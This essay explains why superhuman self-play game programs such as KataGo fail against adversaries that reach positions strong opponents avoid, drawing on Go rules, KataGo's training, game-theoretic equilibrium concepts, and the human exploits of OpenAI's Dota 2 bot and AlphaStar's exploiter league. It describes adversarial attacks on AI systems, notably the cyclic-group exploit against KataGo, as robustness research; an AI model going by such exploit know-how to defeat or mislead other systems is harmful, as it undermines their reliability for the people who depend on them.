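# Why strong opponents never reach the positions where strong game programs fail

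## How a Go program learns, and the rules of Go needed to follow it

KataGo is a free, open-source program that plays the board game Go. David Wu released it in 2019. It learned by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and now plays better than any human professional. In 2022, a group of researchers built an adversary, a program trained to beat one particular opponent, called the victim. Their adversary won almost every game against KataGo, but it plays Go poorly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that a novice on the research team beat the adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. KataGo loses to this weak player largely because of the positions it learned from.

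### Stones, liberties and eyes

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones never move, but they leave the board when captured. Capture depends on liberties, which are the empty intersections next to a stone along the lines. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group is captured. Most rule sets forbid a player to place a stone where it would have no liberty, unless the move captures something.

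Eight white stones in a square, three points to a side, enclose one empty point, which Go players call an eye. The group has thirteen liberties, twelve around the outside and the eye itself. Once Black occupies all twelve outside liberties, Black can play in the eye, because that move takes White's last liberty and captures all eight stones. In a rectangle of three points by five, thirteen white stones can enclose two separate eyes. Black can surround this group completely but never capture it, because a black stone in either eye would have no liberty and would capture nothing while the other eye is open. With rare exceptions, a surrounded group is alive if it can always make two eyes and dead otherwise.

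Dead stones usually stay on the board until the end of the game, because removing them takes moves that could be played elsewhere. In the earlier example of eight white stones with a single eye, suppose Black's surrounding stones also occupy the four corners. Black then has sixteen stones in a closed square. This is a small cyclic group, a connected group that forms a ring around other stones. White's stones fill every point next to the ring on the inside, so its only liberties are the twenty on the outside. If White fills eighteen of those while Black plays elsewhere, White needs two more moves to capture the ring. Black can save it with one move in White's eye, which captures the eight white stones and leaves ample room for two eyes. A beginner who counts liberties can see this. If Black plays elsewhere twice more, White captures all sixteen stones. KataGo loses because it rates larger,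 less regular rings of this kind as safe when they are about to die.

The game ends when both players pass. Each player then scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White receives a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points, for moving second. If Black loses the small ring in the example, White gains 25 points that Black would otherwise have scored, so the difference in score shifts by 50. Few games between good players end with a margin close to 50 points.

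Go players measure strength in kyu and dan. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu as they improve. The amateur dan grades come next and count up from 1 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale from 1 to 9. A difference of one grade between amateurs is worth roughly one extra stone at the start of the game. Wang and colleagues' adversary played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, and settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. It chose its moves in those games as though it were facing KataGo, so it may have won fewer than it could have. The researchers doubt that this made much difference, since the adversary's tricks carry over poorly even from one version of KataGo to another.

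### Training by self-play

A position is everything about the game at one moment that affects what can happen next. In Go, that means the stones on the board, whose turn it is, the rules being used, and enough of the game's history to apply the rule against repeating an earlier board. A policy assigns a probability to each move in every position, including positions that never come up.

KataGo chooses its moves by combining a neural network with a search. The network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a position and has two main outputs, which are a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Some earlier programs used separate policy and value networks to produce these, but KataGo uses two branches of one network. Its training method follows that of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go,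 chess and shogi through self-play, meaning games against itself or its earlier versions. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo's version in detail.

Training begins with random weights and therefore with random play. Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Every step of the search starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At each fork it takes the move c with the highest value of

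V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + n(c)).

Here V(c) is the average estimated result of the positions already examined beyond that move, P(c) is the probability that the network gives the move, n(c) is the number of earlier search steps, called visits, that went through it, and N is the total number of visits over all the moves available from the same position. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and the network evaluates it. A program with more visits per move it plays looks further ahead.

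The first term of the formula favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest is a bonus for moves that the network recommends and the search has seldom tried. Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. An untried move that the network rates at one chance in five receives a bonus of 2.2, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, while an untried move rated at one in a thousand receives 0.011. Search therefore corrects the network's judgement mostly in lines of play that the network already favours. During training, Wu mixes random noise into the probabilities at the top of the tree so that the search also tries some unlikely moves.

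The program then picks a move roughly in proportion to the visits each one received, and carries on until the game ends. Looking ahead usually makes the spread of visits a better guide than the network's first guess, so it serves as the lesson for the next round. For each recorded position, the main part of the error that training reduces is

−Σ π(m) log p(m) − 1.5 log w,

where π(m) is the share of visits that went to move m (after some pruning of the exploratory ones), p(m) is the network's probability for that move, and w is the probability that the network gave to the side that actually won or lost doing so. Adjusting the weights to shrink this error pulls the move probabilities towards the search's choices and the winning estimate towards the real result. The improved network guides a better search, the better search produces better games, and the cycle repeats.

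The error is a sum over recorded positions, so a position missing from the record adds nothing to it. The network still gives an output for that position, as it does for any board, but no game result has directly corrected that output. The network extrapolates it from positions that self-play games reached or were started from.

That record is large. Wu's main training run lasted 19 days and produced 4.2 million games and about 241 million training samples, and the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked was trained on about 57 million games. But Go has roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, so nearly every position in a serious game is new to the program. KataGo handles most of them very well because they resemble positions in the record, and it is most likely to fail where the resemblance is weak.

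Two features of the process further narrow the range of positions a program learns from. It trains only on a moving window of recent samples, which held about 22 million by the end of Wu's main run, so positions that stronger versions no longer reach drop out of the training data. In that run, a new network also replaced the current one only after winning at least 100 of 200 test games against it, and the two networks played in almost the same way.

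Wu also took steps to widen the range of positions the program trains on. On a full-size board, the program plays the first 14 or so moves, on average, straight from the network's probabilities without searching. One game in twenty is a handicap game, in which Black may get free moves at the start. Another one in twenty branches off early with an unusual move, the best of a handful picked at random. In 2.5% of positions, the program tries an alternative move. The project later added custom starting positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches, such as the complicated variations of one notorious opening.

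Wu thought that most of the original variety very likely had only a limited effect on strength. He added it mainly to make KataGo useful to amateurs analysing their own, much messier games. If he was right, a program can lack experience in many kinds of position without it showing in its results against strong opponents. Random early moves vary the starting positions, but they are unlikely to produce a hundred-move plan that no competent player would attempt.

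### How many visits make KataGo superhuman

Estimates of KataGo's strength use the Elo scale, on which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins. A gap of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. Wang and colleagues rate KataGo without any search at about 2738, the level of a weak professional. With 8 visits per move, they rate it at about 3063, good enough for the world's top 500, and beyond 128 visits they judge it superhuman. At 512 visits they estimate a rating of 4500, compared with 3845 for the top human at the time. Later networks need less search. Tseng and colleagues rate the December 2023 network at 3951 with only 64 visits, compared with 3877 for the highest human rating on record at that time.

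Wang and colleagues estimated these figures indirectly, rather than by playing KataGo against many professionals. They started from ELF OpenGo, a Go program built at Facebook, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. They assumed that it would beat the strongest human at least nine times in ten, then used the results of matches between programs to estimate KataGo's strength. They acknowledge that the assumption is a little generous, because a 20–0 record establishes only a win rate of at least about 83% at the usual level of statistical confidence. An error of a hundred points or so would shift the threshold of 128 visits, but it would hardly matter at the thousands of visits KataGo used in many of the attacks.

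### Non-transitivity and exploitability

Chaining results together in this way assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Any rating that gives each player a single number relies on the same assumption. In rock-paper-scissors, the standard counterexample, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock, so the three can't be ranked by strength. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a game non-transitive if it contains even one such failure.

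KataGo, the adversary and a human amateur form a cycle of this kind. Wang and colleagues treat the cycle as evidence of a genuine exploit, since a program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would beat amateurs too. Elo ratings predict results well among players who win by ordinary means, but not when KataGo meets an opponent built to exploit its particular mistakes.

Game theory has a measure for that case. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. Such a game has a value, the result that each side can secure for itself however well the other plays. If the players swap colours from game to game, neither has an advantage and the value is an even score, or 50%. Now fix one player's policy, π, and let the opponent choose the policy that does best against it, its best response. The exploitability of π is the amount by which the best response beats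 the value:

exploitability(π) = max<sub>σ</sub> w(σ, π) − ½,

where w(σ, π) is the share of games that policy σ wins against π, with a draw counted as half a win. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses every round to paper and has an exploitability of ½, the worst possible. A player who picks each option a third of the time, at random, has an exploitability of zero, because no opponent can do better than break even. When each player's policy is a best response to the other's, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, and in a zero-sum game an equilibrium policy cannot be exploited at all.

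Go has too many positions for anyone to compute the best response to a Go program, but any opponent someone finds gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability. If an adversary wins 90 games out of 100 against KataGo, playing each colour in half of them, then KataGo's exploitability is at least 40 percentage points, and an undiscovered opponent may do better. The program's victories over champions don't give an upper bound, because the maximum in the formula is taken over every possible policy, including those that lose to beginners.

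## 1950s to 1990s: what game theory says about positions that good play does not reach

A policy specifies how to play in every position, but two competent players will reach only a tiny share of them. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, game theorists gave several different answers to how much a policy's choices in the other positions matter. A game small enough to solve by hand shows where those answers differ.

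### A game with one odd move

Player B moves first and plays either normally or oddly. After a normal move, each side wins half the games. After an odd move, everything depends on A's reply. With the sound reply A wins 95% of the time, and with the wrong one only 5%. If A finds the sound reply with probability q, A wins

0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.9q

of the games in which B plays oddly, and B wins the remaining 0.95 − 0.9q. A normal move gives B 50%, so the odd move pays only if q is below 0.5.

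The percentages stand in for the rest of the game, which in Go could be another hundred moves. If B always plays normally, the position after the odd move is off-path, meaning that these two players never or almost never reach it. Changing q then changes A's policy without affecting A's results.

### The minimax guarantee and Nash equilibrium

In 1928, the mathematician John von Neumann proved that each side in a finite two-player zero-sum game can secure the game's value, if necessary by choosing some moves at random:

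max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>σ</sub> w(π, σ) = min<sub>σ</sub> max<sub>π</sub> w(π, σ).

The left side is the best result that A can guarantee when B picks the most damaging policy σ. The right side is the lowest result that B can hold A to. A policy that achieves A's guarantee is a minimax policy. In the example, A can guarantee the smaller of 0.5 and 0.05 + 0.9q, which is 50% for any q of at least 0.5 but only 5% for q = 0.

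John Nash published his equilibrium concept, in which each player's policy is a best response to the others, in the early 1950s. It applies to games with any number of players and any payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium policy is also a minimax policy. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives this as the reason why self-play that reaches equilibrium in such games is safe against any later opponent.

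In every Nash equilibrium of the example, B always plays normally, and q can be anything from 0.5 to 1. If B sometimes played oddly, A's best response would be to find the sound reply every time, and B would win only 5% of the games in which it played oddly.

A's reply to the odd move therefore matters to a Nash equilibrium only as a deterrent, and it only has to be good enough that the opponent gains nothing by playing the move. With q = 0.5, nobody can exploit A. But if a weak player makes the odd move by mistake, A wins half of those games when it could have won 95% of them. An equilibrium policy can thus be poor at punishing mistakes. KataGo's fault is worse, because its replies in some positions are bad enough for an opponent to profit from reaching them.

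### Selten's perfect equilibrium

To rule out equilibria that depend on bad play in unreached positions, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1965 that the players' policies should form an equilibrium in every subgame as well as in the whole game. A subgame is a part of the game that starts from one position and could be played as a game of its own. Every position in Go starts one, since both players can see the whole board. In the example, the subgame after the odd move consists of A's reply, and A's only best response there is the sound one, so Selten's condition requires q = 1.

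Ten years later, in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, Selten (1975) judged this condition too weak and renamed it subgame perfection. It doesn't constrain an unreached decision that doesn't start a subgame, which is common when players move simultaneously or hide information from each other. In his stricter version, now called trembling-hand perfection, each player's hand occasionally slips, so every possible move has at least a small probability. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of these games with slips, as the probability of a slip shrinks to zero. Selten proved that every finite game has at least one, as long as the players never forget what they knew or did.

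Suppose B's hand slips into the odd move with probability ε. A's share of wins is then

(1 − ε) × 0.5 + ε × (0.05 + 0.9q).

Raising q from 0 to 1 gains A 0.9ε. This is positive for any ε above zero, so A's best response is to make q as large as its own slips allow, and q approaches 1 as those slips vanish. An ideal reasoner would pursue even a gain of one win in a billion games, but a program that learns from the results of its games would first have to detect that gain in them.

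### Self-confirming equilibrium

These equilibrium concepts do not specify how players come to know each other's policies. Players who must learn those policies from experience see only the moves their opponents make, not what the opponents would have done in positions that did not come up.

The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine built a new equilibrium concept around this limit in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993). Each player's policy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, but those beliefs have to be right only along the path of play, whereas Nash equilibrium requires them to be right everywhere. *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Kamada, 2015) traces the idea's forerunners. In 1977 Frank Hahn described firms that misjudge demand at prices they never charge, and in 1987 Pierpaolo Battigalli defined a version for games.

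In the example, suppose A would always answer the odd move with the wrong reply, so q = 0, but B believes A would reply soundly and therefore plays normally. Both players then meet the definition. B's belief about A is false, but no game contradicts it because B never plays the odd move. A correctly expects B to play normally, so any plan for answering the odd move is a best response, because A never has to carry it out.

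| Concept | What A's reply to the odd move must achieve | Permitted q | A's worst-case share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax policy | Secure the game's value against any opponent | 0.5 to 1 | 50% |
| Nash equilibrium | Leave B nothing to gain from the odd move | 0.5 to 1 | 50% |
| Subgame-perfect or trembling-hand equilibrium | Win as often as possible | 1 | 50% |
| Self-confirming equilibrium | Nothing, if B never plays oddly | 0 to 1 | 5% to 50% |

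One objection is that A would surely pick the sound reply if it knew the odds. In 1999, Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine took account of this by adding the assumption that players know one another's payoffs and use that knowledge to predict moves off the path. In a two-move game such as this one, this assumption brings back q = 1, so q = 0 can last only if A misjudges what its replies lead to. That mistake would be strange if the game ended straight after the reply, but it is easy to make when a hundred moves follow and A can only estimate how they will go.

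The weaker definition allows many more policies, but it hardly changes what happens when two players meet. Fudenberg and Levine's review *Learning and Equilibrium* (2009) reports that every self-confirming outcome of a two-player game is also a Nash equilibrium outcome, if each player acts on a single set of beliefs. The example shows why, because giving A the sound reply that B expects makes B's false belief about A true without changing any game between them. The two policies then form a Nash equilibrium.

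The equivalence applies only to the games that A and B play against each other, not to their policies. With q = 0, A gets exactly the same results against B as an equilibrium player would, but some other opponent could beat A 95% of the time. Someone who saw only the games between A and B could not tell whether A was an equilibrium player.

With three players, even the outcomes can differ from those of a Nash equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine describe a game in which the first two players each receive 1 if both continue. If either stops, a third player, who can't tell which one stopped, gives 3 to one of them and nothing to the other. Player 1 continues if she thinks the 3 would probably go to player 2, and player 2 continues if he thinks it would probably go to player 1. They can't both be right, so no Nash equilibrium has both continuing for certain. But as long as both continue, the third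 player never acts, so neither finds out who is wrong. This conflict between beliefs can't arise with only two players, because only one other person can be wrong about each player's policy.

The 1993 paper contained a broader theorem about when self-confirming and Nash outcomes coincide. *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gave a counterexample and proved a corrected version. The correction does not affect the result for games in which players can always tell who left the expected path, which include all two-player games.

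Fudenberg and Levine's *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (2009) points out that outcomes in two-player games can still differ from Nash if a whole population fills each role and its members hold different beliefs, or if the players have to learn the odds of chance events as well as each other's policies. In the example, if A won only 40% of games after the odd move even with the sound reply, B should play the odd move in every game. But if B wrongly thinks that the odd move loses whatever A does, B never tries it and the two go on splitting their games evenly, which is no longer a Nash outcome. Go has no chance events, but no player can calculate the results of most positions, so mistakes about what a move leads to can have the same effect.

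### What an unreached error costs

A formula from the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, puts a price on errors of this kind. Kakade and Langford (2002) derived it in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* for a single agent that collects rewards over time. For a game with one result at the end and a fixed opponent, it becomes

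w(π\*, σ) − w(π, σ) = Σ d(s) × e(s).

Here π is A's policy, σ is the opponent's, and π\* is a policy that makes the best move against σ in every position. The sum runs over the positions s in which A is to move. The reach probability d(s) is the probability that a game between π and σ reaches s. The size of the error, e(s), is the average amount by which A's choice at s lowers its chance of winning, assuming A plays perfectly from then on.

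The formula comes from following A's chance of winning under perfect play through a single game. B's moves leave that chance unchanged on average, because it already allows for how B plays, so only A's inferior moves lower the average. Adding up these drops over each game and averaging across all games gives the difference between A's results and the best possible ones. An error therefore lowers A's average result by its size multiplied by how often games against this opponent reach the position where A makes it.

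In the example, the error lowers A's chance of winning by 0.9 × (1 − q) whenever B plays the odd move. If A always gets the reply wrong and its rivals play the odd move once in 2,000 games, its overall win rate is lower by 0.9 ÷ 2,000 = 0.00045, or 0.045 percentage points. A wins 49.9775% of its games instead of 50.0225%.

Detecting a difference that small from overall results would take millions of games. Over n games between evenly matched players, the standard error of the win rate is about 0.5 ÷ √n, so n has to be about 4.9 million for 0.00045 to equal two standard errors. That assumes the testers already know the exact win rate to expect from a sound player. If they have to measure it too, each version needs about ten million games.

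Sorting the games by opening would expose the problem far sooner. In 40,000 games, rivals would play the odd move about 20 times, and A would win about one of them. The error is easy to see in the right position, but a win rate or an Elo rating hides it by averaging over all the games.

Against a rival that always plays oddly, the reach probability is 1, so the same error lowers A's win rate by 90 percentage points and the rival wins 95% of the games. A's policy and the size of its error are the same in both cases.

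The same weighting affects what a program learns. An error that loses one percentage point in a position that comes up in every game reduces A's results 22 times as much as the odd-move error, so a method that improves the policy by following its average results will mostly work on the common error. Kakade and Langford identify this as the fundamental problem with policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy step by step to raise its average reward. Improvements in unlikely positions barely change that average, even when the policy needs them to become nearly optimal.

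Two examples show how an agent can miss the experience it needs to learn. In the first, an agent starts at the left end of a line of 50 positions and has three possible moves, two of which take it left and one right. Moving at random, it needs about 10<sup>15</sup> steps on average to reach the goal at the other end, and until it gets there it has nothing to learn from. The second example has only two positions, and the agent initially spends 80% of its time in one and 20% in the other. As it learns to do better in the common position, it stays there longer, and its share of time in the rare one falls as low as one in ten million. Progress almost stops, although a much better policy exists, because the agent now gets too little experience of the rare position.

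Kakade and Langford propose starting the agent from a wider spread of positions than it would reach on its own, much as KataGo's developers do for some of its self-play games. In principle this does no harm, because a policy that is optimal everywhere does best from any set of starting positions. But a program that can represent only some policies may have to play some positions worse in order to play others better, and the policy that does best on the wider spread may do badly from the ordinary start.

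### Why a competent rival stays away

B can have good reason to avoid the odd move. It wins only 5% of the time against the sound reply, so a rival that expects a competent opponent plays something else. Even if B puts the chance of a wrong reply at 40%, its expected chance of winning with the odd move is 0.95 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 41%, which is still worse than with normal play. A skilled rival, meaning one that plays well against opponents in general but has no special knowledge of A, will try the odd move only if it thinks A is more likely than not to reply wrongly. The better A's reputation, the less likely the rival is to think so.

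B may also avoid the position because it misjudges it as A does. If B also thinks the wrong reply wins for A, the odd move looks pointless to B whichever reply A chooses.

If B learns exactly how A would reply, what B does next depends on which explanation is correct. If B had avoided the odd move because it feared the sound reply, it would switch to that move at once and win 95% of its games. If B shared A's misjudgement, it would consider A's wrong reply correct and play as before. To exploit the error, it would first have to discover that the position favours its own side, and in a long game it would also have to learn how to win from there.

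If B avoids a route because it has correctly worked out that the route loses to a sound reply, the route's absence from the record is evidence about the game, but not about whether A knows the reply. The absence is evidence about neither if B simply shares A's misjudgement. Shared misjudgements are hard to avoid in self-play because the same network usually plays both sides. A separately trained rival may have different blind spots, and a field of such rivals is more likely to include some that do.

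If B wrongly thinks the odd move is good, B plays it, loses and learns that it is bad, but if B wrongly thinks it is bad, B never plays it and never discovers the mistake. Fudenberg and Levine make this point about economic policy. A government that believes permanent inflation will bring a permanent boom can try it and find out that it doesn't. A government that wrongly believes lower taxes on the successful would leave investment unchanged has no reason to lower them, so it never learns that investment would rise.

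A has even less chance to learn than B, because A can reply only when B chooses to play oddly. Fudenberg and Levine's *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2006) examines this situation through a law in the Code of Hammurabi. A man accused of a crime had to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house, and if he survived, the accuser was put to death. The law deters false accusations if people believe the river drowns the guilty more often than the innocent.

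In the paper's model, people are rational and patient, and they experiment when young. They soon discard the belief that lightning strikes criminals, because anyone can commit a crime and wait. The belief about the river lasts because potential criminals try crime, are punished and stop, which makes crimes rare. An accuser can test the river only after a crime, and has little reason to take the risk when the lesson may not be useful again for years. Patience is enough to correct false beliefs about what follows one departure from the usual path, but false beliefs about what follows two departures can last indefinitely.

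Laboratory experiments suggest that people lose a lot of money by leaving alternatives untested. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Fudenberg and Levine distinguish between losses that players could recognise from what they had already seen and losses that only a different choice would have revealed. Proposers' losses of the second kind were three to five times as large as the losses that responders knowingly accepted by turning money down. However, the subjects typically played only about ten rounds, and it takes several to learn how often people reject any given offer. The results show that people rarely experiment in short encounters, but they are weaker evidence about professionals who have played thousands of games.

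### Why the proofs about self-play do not cover real training

Several theorems show that players who learn from playing each other approach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. If these theorems applied to KataGo's training, its exploitability would approach zero, but they require information that a real training run doesn't have.

The oldest result concerns fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951. In each round, both players choose a best response to the average of the other's past choices. Julia Robinson proved the same year that these averages approach equilibrium in zero-sum games. But the procedure assumes that each player sees the other's whole policy after every round, including replies to moves that nobody made.

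In the example, the outcome depends on whether B can see A's policy or only the moves on the board. Suppose that in round one B plays normally and A's policy contains the wrong reply to the odd move. If B can see the policy, B notices the flaw and plays the odd move in round two. A has now met the move and switches to the sound reply from round three onwards. B keeps playing the odd move until sound replies make up more than half of A's record, which happens by round six, and then returns to normal play for good. A's reply stays sound. If B could see only the moves, and started out believing that A would reply soundly, B would keep playing normally and A's policy would keep the wrong reply.

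More recent proofs use regret, which is how much more a player would have won over the same series of games by using the best single policy throughout. MacQueen and Wright describe the general result that if both players' average regret shrinks to zero, their average policies approach equilibrium. When neither player's average regret exceeds ε, A's exploitability is at most 2ε.

With q = 0 and B always playing normally, B's regret is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 per game, so the theorem doesn't apply and guarantees nothing about A. But B can discover this regret only by trying the odd move or working out its consequences some other way. Regret is measured against all possible policies, while a self-play program compares its play only with the alternatives it has tried or examined. Moreover, the theorem is about the average of all the policies used during training, whereas programs normally play with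 their latest network.

A program could in principle close the gap by experimenting, but whether it does depends on how often the players experiment. Suppose that in game number t each player tries an unusual move with probability 1/t. After a million games, B will have played unusual moves about 14 times on average, and this number grows without limit. But A tries a different reply to one of these moves only if both players experiment in the same game, which has probability 1/t². Even over an endless series of games, this is expected to happen only about 1.6 times. Fudenberg and Levine use this calculation to explain why players may learn what follows their own departures from the path but never learn how best to answer someone else's.

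Experimenting at a fixed rate avoids this problem, because if every move always keeps some minimum probability, play reaches every position again and again. Players then learn the best final moves first, then the best moves before those, and so on back to the start. But this takes a long time. A plan that needs ten unusual moves in a row, each with a probability of one in ten, comes up by chance once in ten billion games. That is about 175 times as many games as were used to train the KataGo network that lost to the adversary. And if the ten moves work only when the next twenty are also accurate, most of those rare trials will end in defeat and teach the program that the plan is bad.

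A network's ability to generalise is supposed to make up for missing experience, and usually it does. It also weakens the guarantees. A standard result that Kakade and Langford quote concerns a program that improves its policy by choosing the moves its estimates rate highest. The new policy can be worse than the old one by at most

2γε ÷ (1 − γ),

where γ, a number below 1, is the weight given to a reward one step later, and ε is the largest error in the program's estimates for any position. With γ = 0.99, an error of just 1% of the maximum reward in a single position raises the limit to 198% of the maximum, which guarantees nothing. Self-play training reduces the average error over the positions in its record, and it can do that while leaving very large errors elsewhere.

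In 2005 the economist Philippe Jehiel proposed an equilibrium concept that shows how generalising can preserve a mistake despite some evidence against it. His players sort positions into classes and expect the same behaviour throughout each class. In an example from Fudenberg and Levine's review, chance picks state A two-thirds of the time and state B otherwise, and player 1 tries to match player 2, who always plays the move named after the state. A player 1 who lumps the states together expects move A two-thirds of the time in both, so he always plays it and loses every game in state B. If program A's network treats the position after the odd move as part of a familiar class, and the wrong reply works in the other 1,999 cases out of 2,000, the exception will barely change the class average.

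Many self-play methods include a step that, if carried out exactly, would find the odd move immediately. Zhang and colleagues describe a general procedure in which each round trains a new policy against a mixture of the existing ones and then adds it to the pool. An exact best response to A would play the odd move from its first game and win 95% of the time, and the next policy would have to learn the sound reply. In Go, though, the new policy comes from a limited training run, and if it starts as a copy of A, it starts with A's evaluation of the odd move.

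## 2016 to 2022: self-play champions and the first opponents trained to exploit them

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. It had learned from 30 million positions in human expert games and then improved through self-play. A year later, DeepMind showed with AlphaGo Zero that the program didn't need the human games (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). AlphaZero then reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go (*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, 2023).

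These successes suggested that self-play could produce robust play as well as strong play. A program that trains against itself always has an opponent of its own strength. If it discovers a trick, it then faces that trick itself and has to learn the counter. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have found most of the easy exploits already, leaving only the harder ones. They also mention a parallel with image recognition, where training a program on deliberately misleading pictures makes it somewhat harder to fool. Self-play seems to provide this kind of training automatically.

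The drawback of self-play is that the program only faces opponents that play as it does. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that training against the current version of oneself can lead to overfitting, where the program learns to beat that one opponent rather than to play well. In 2017, visitors to a video game tournament showed how much a self-play champion could fail to learn.

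### Human tricks against the Dota bots

In Dota 2, two teams of five players control characters called heroes, who fight alongside streams of computer-controlled soldiers called creeps. Some tournaments include a one-against-one version, which a player can win by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower. OpenAI trained a bot for this version, mostly through self-play. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the bot barely beat a semi-professional tester for the first time on 8 July 2017. By 11 August it had beaten several top professionals, including the former world champion Dendi and Sumail, who lost 6–0 and called the bot unbeatable.

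OpenAI's *Dota 2*, which first announced the result, credited self-play with teaching the bot to improvise in unfamiliar situations. Upcomer's *Elon Musk's OpenAI bot beats top Dota 2 players* reported that Greg Brockman, one of the company's leaders, told the tournament audience that the bot had explored far more strategies than any human.

OpenAI then let visitors to the tournament try to beat the bot by any means. They played more than 1,000 games, and by the end of the first night they had claimed all 50 prizes for winning, according to the technology site htxt. OpenAI sorted the successful methods into three kinds. In the first, the player repeatedly provoked the bot's creeps as soon as they appeared, until dozens were chasing the player around the map and the bot's tower eventually fell. In the second, the player bought two items that made their hero much faster than the bot at the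 start, used the speed for an early kill, and then found a way to get one more. The third took a lot of skill, because the player had to land three to five spells in quick succession at the start of the game.

The bot had also lost one game to a professional, Pajkatt, and the cause of that loss is clearer. He bought a magic wand, an item that restores health, unusually early, then lured the bot into a fight and healed himself during it. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against anyone with an early wand, because OpenAI had trained it with a fixed list of a few dozen item combinations that didn't include this one. The reach probability of such a fight in training was therefore zero, however many games the bot played. OpenAI added the combination to the list and trained the bot further.

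Two days later, a new version of the bot began to lose a lot of health at the start of each game. It turned out to be baiting its opponent into attacking rashly. More self-play fixed the bot's own weakness to this trick without any help, because the bot now met the bait in its own games and learned to counter it. Self-play can correct a weakness to any trick that the program itself uses, but the early wand came up in the bot's games only after a person had added it.

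OpenAI thought it could fix the other weaknesses in the one-against-one game the same way, but expected the full game to need a program that could handle situations it had never seen. In 2019 the company opened OpenAI Five, its program for the full game, to the public for four days. More than 15,000 people took part, and the program won 99.4% of 7,215 games, according to *Our New DoTA-Playing Overlords*. OpenAI said that nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out.

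This is better evidence than a few games against champions, but if five people played in each game, the average visitor played between two and three games, which left little time to find a trick and practise it. There were also signs of gaps in the program's play. In *OpenAI bot crushes Dota 2 champions*, on an internet forum, Galdorf quotes a press report about pulling, a common human technique that diverts creeps from their usual path. According to the report, OpenAI's program had apparently never learned the technique in millions of games against itself, and had no effective response when humans used it.

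### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind tried a more systematic remedy in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only part of what the opponent is doing. Many of the game's strategies beat one another in cycles. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a program that trained in a league of opponents, some of which existed only to find weaknesses in the others.

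A network first learned to predict human moves from 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players. This stage alone produced a program better than 84% of ranked humans. DeepMind then made twelve copies and trained them by reinforcement learning for 44 days. At intervals it added a copy of each learner to the league and did not train that copy further. By the end, the league had produced almost 900 players.

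A uniform choice among so many opponents would waste most games on players that the learner already beats. AlphaStar instead gives opponent B a probability of

f(x<sub>B</sub>) ÷ Σ f(x<sub>C</sub>), with f(x) = (1 − x)<sup>p</sup>,

where x<sub>B</sub> is the learner's current chance of beating B, the sum runs over all the candidates C, and p sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose the learner beats 899 players 90% of the time and the remaining one, an exploiter, only 5% of the time. A uniform choice would pick the exploiter in about 0.1% of games. With p = 2, the exploiter's weight is 0.95² = 0.9025 and each of the others has a weight of 0.01, so the exploiter is the opponent in about 9% of games. Vinyals and colleagues chose this weighting partly because exploits are strong but rare, and a learner trained on a uniform mixture could simply ignore them.

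StarCraft players choose one of three "races" with different units, so DeepMind trained three kinds of learner in the league for each race: one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters.

| Learner | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Return to the imitation stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players, favouring the hardest; 15% past main exploiters and main agents it can no longer beat | At regular intervals | Never |
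| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with some games against their earlier versions while it wins less than 20% | After it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or at a time limit | After every copy |
| League exploiter | All past players, favouring the hardest | After it beats every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or at a time limit | After one copy in four |

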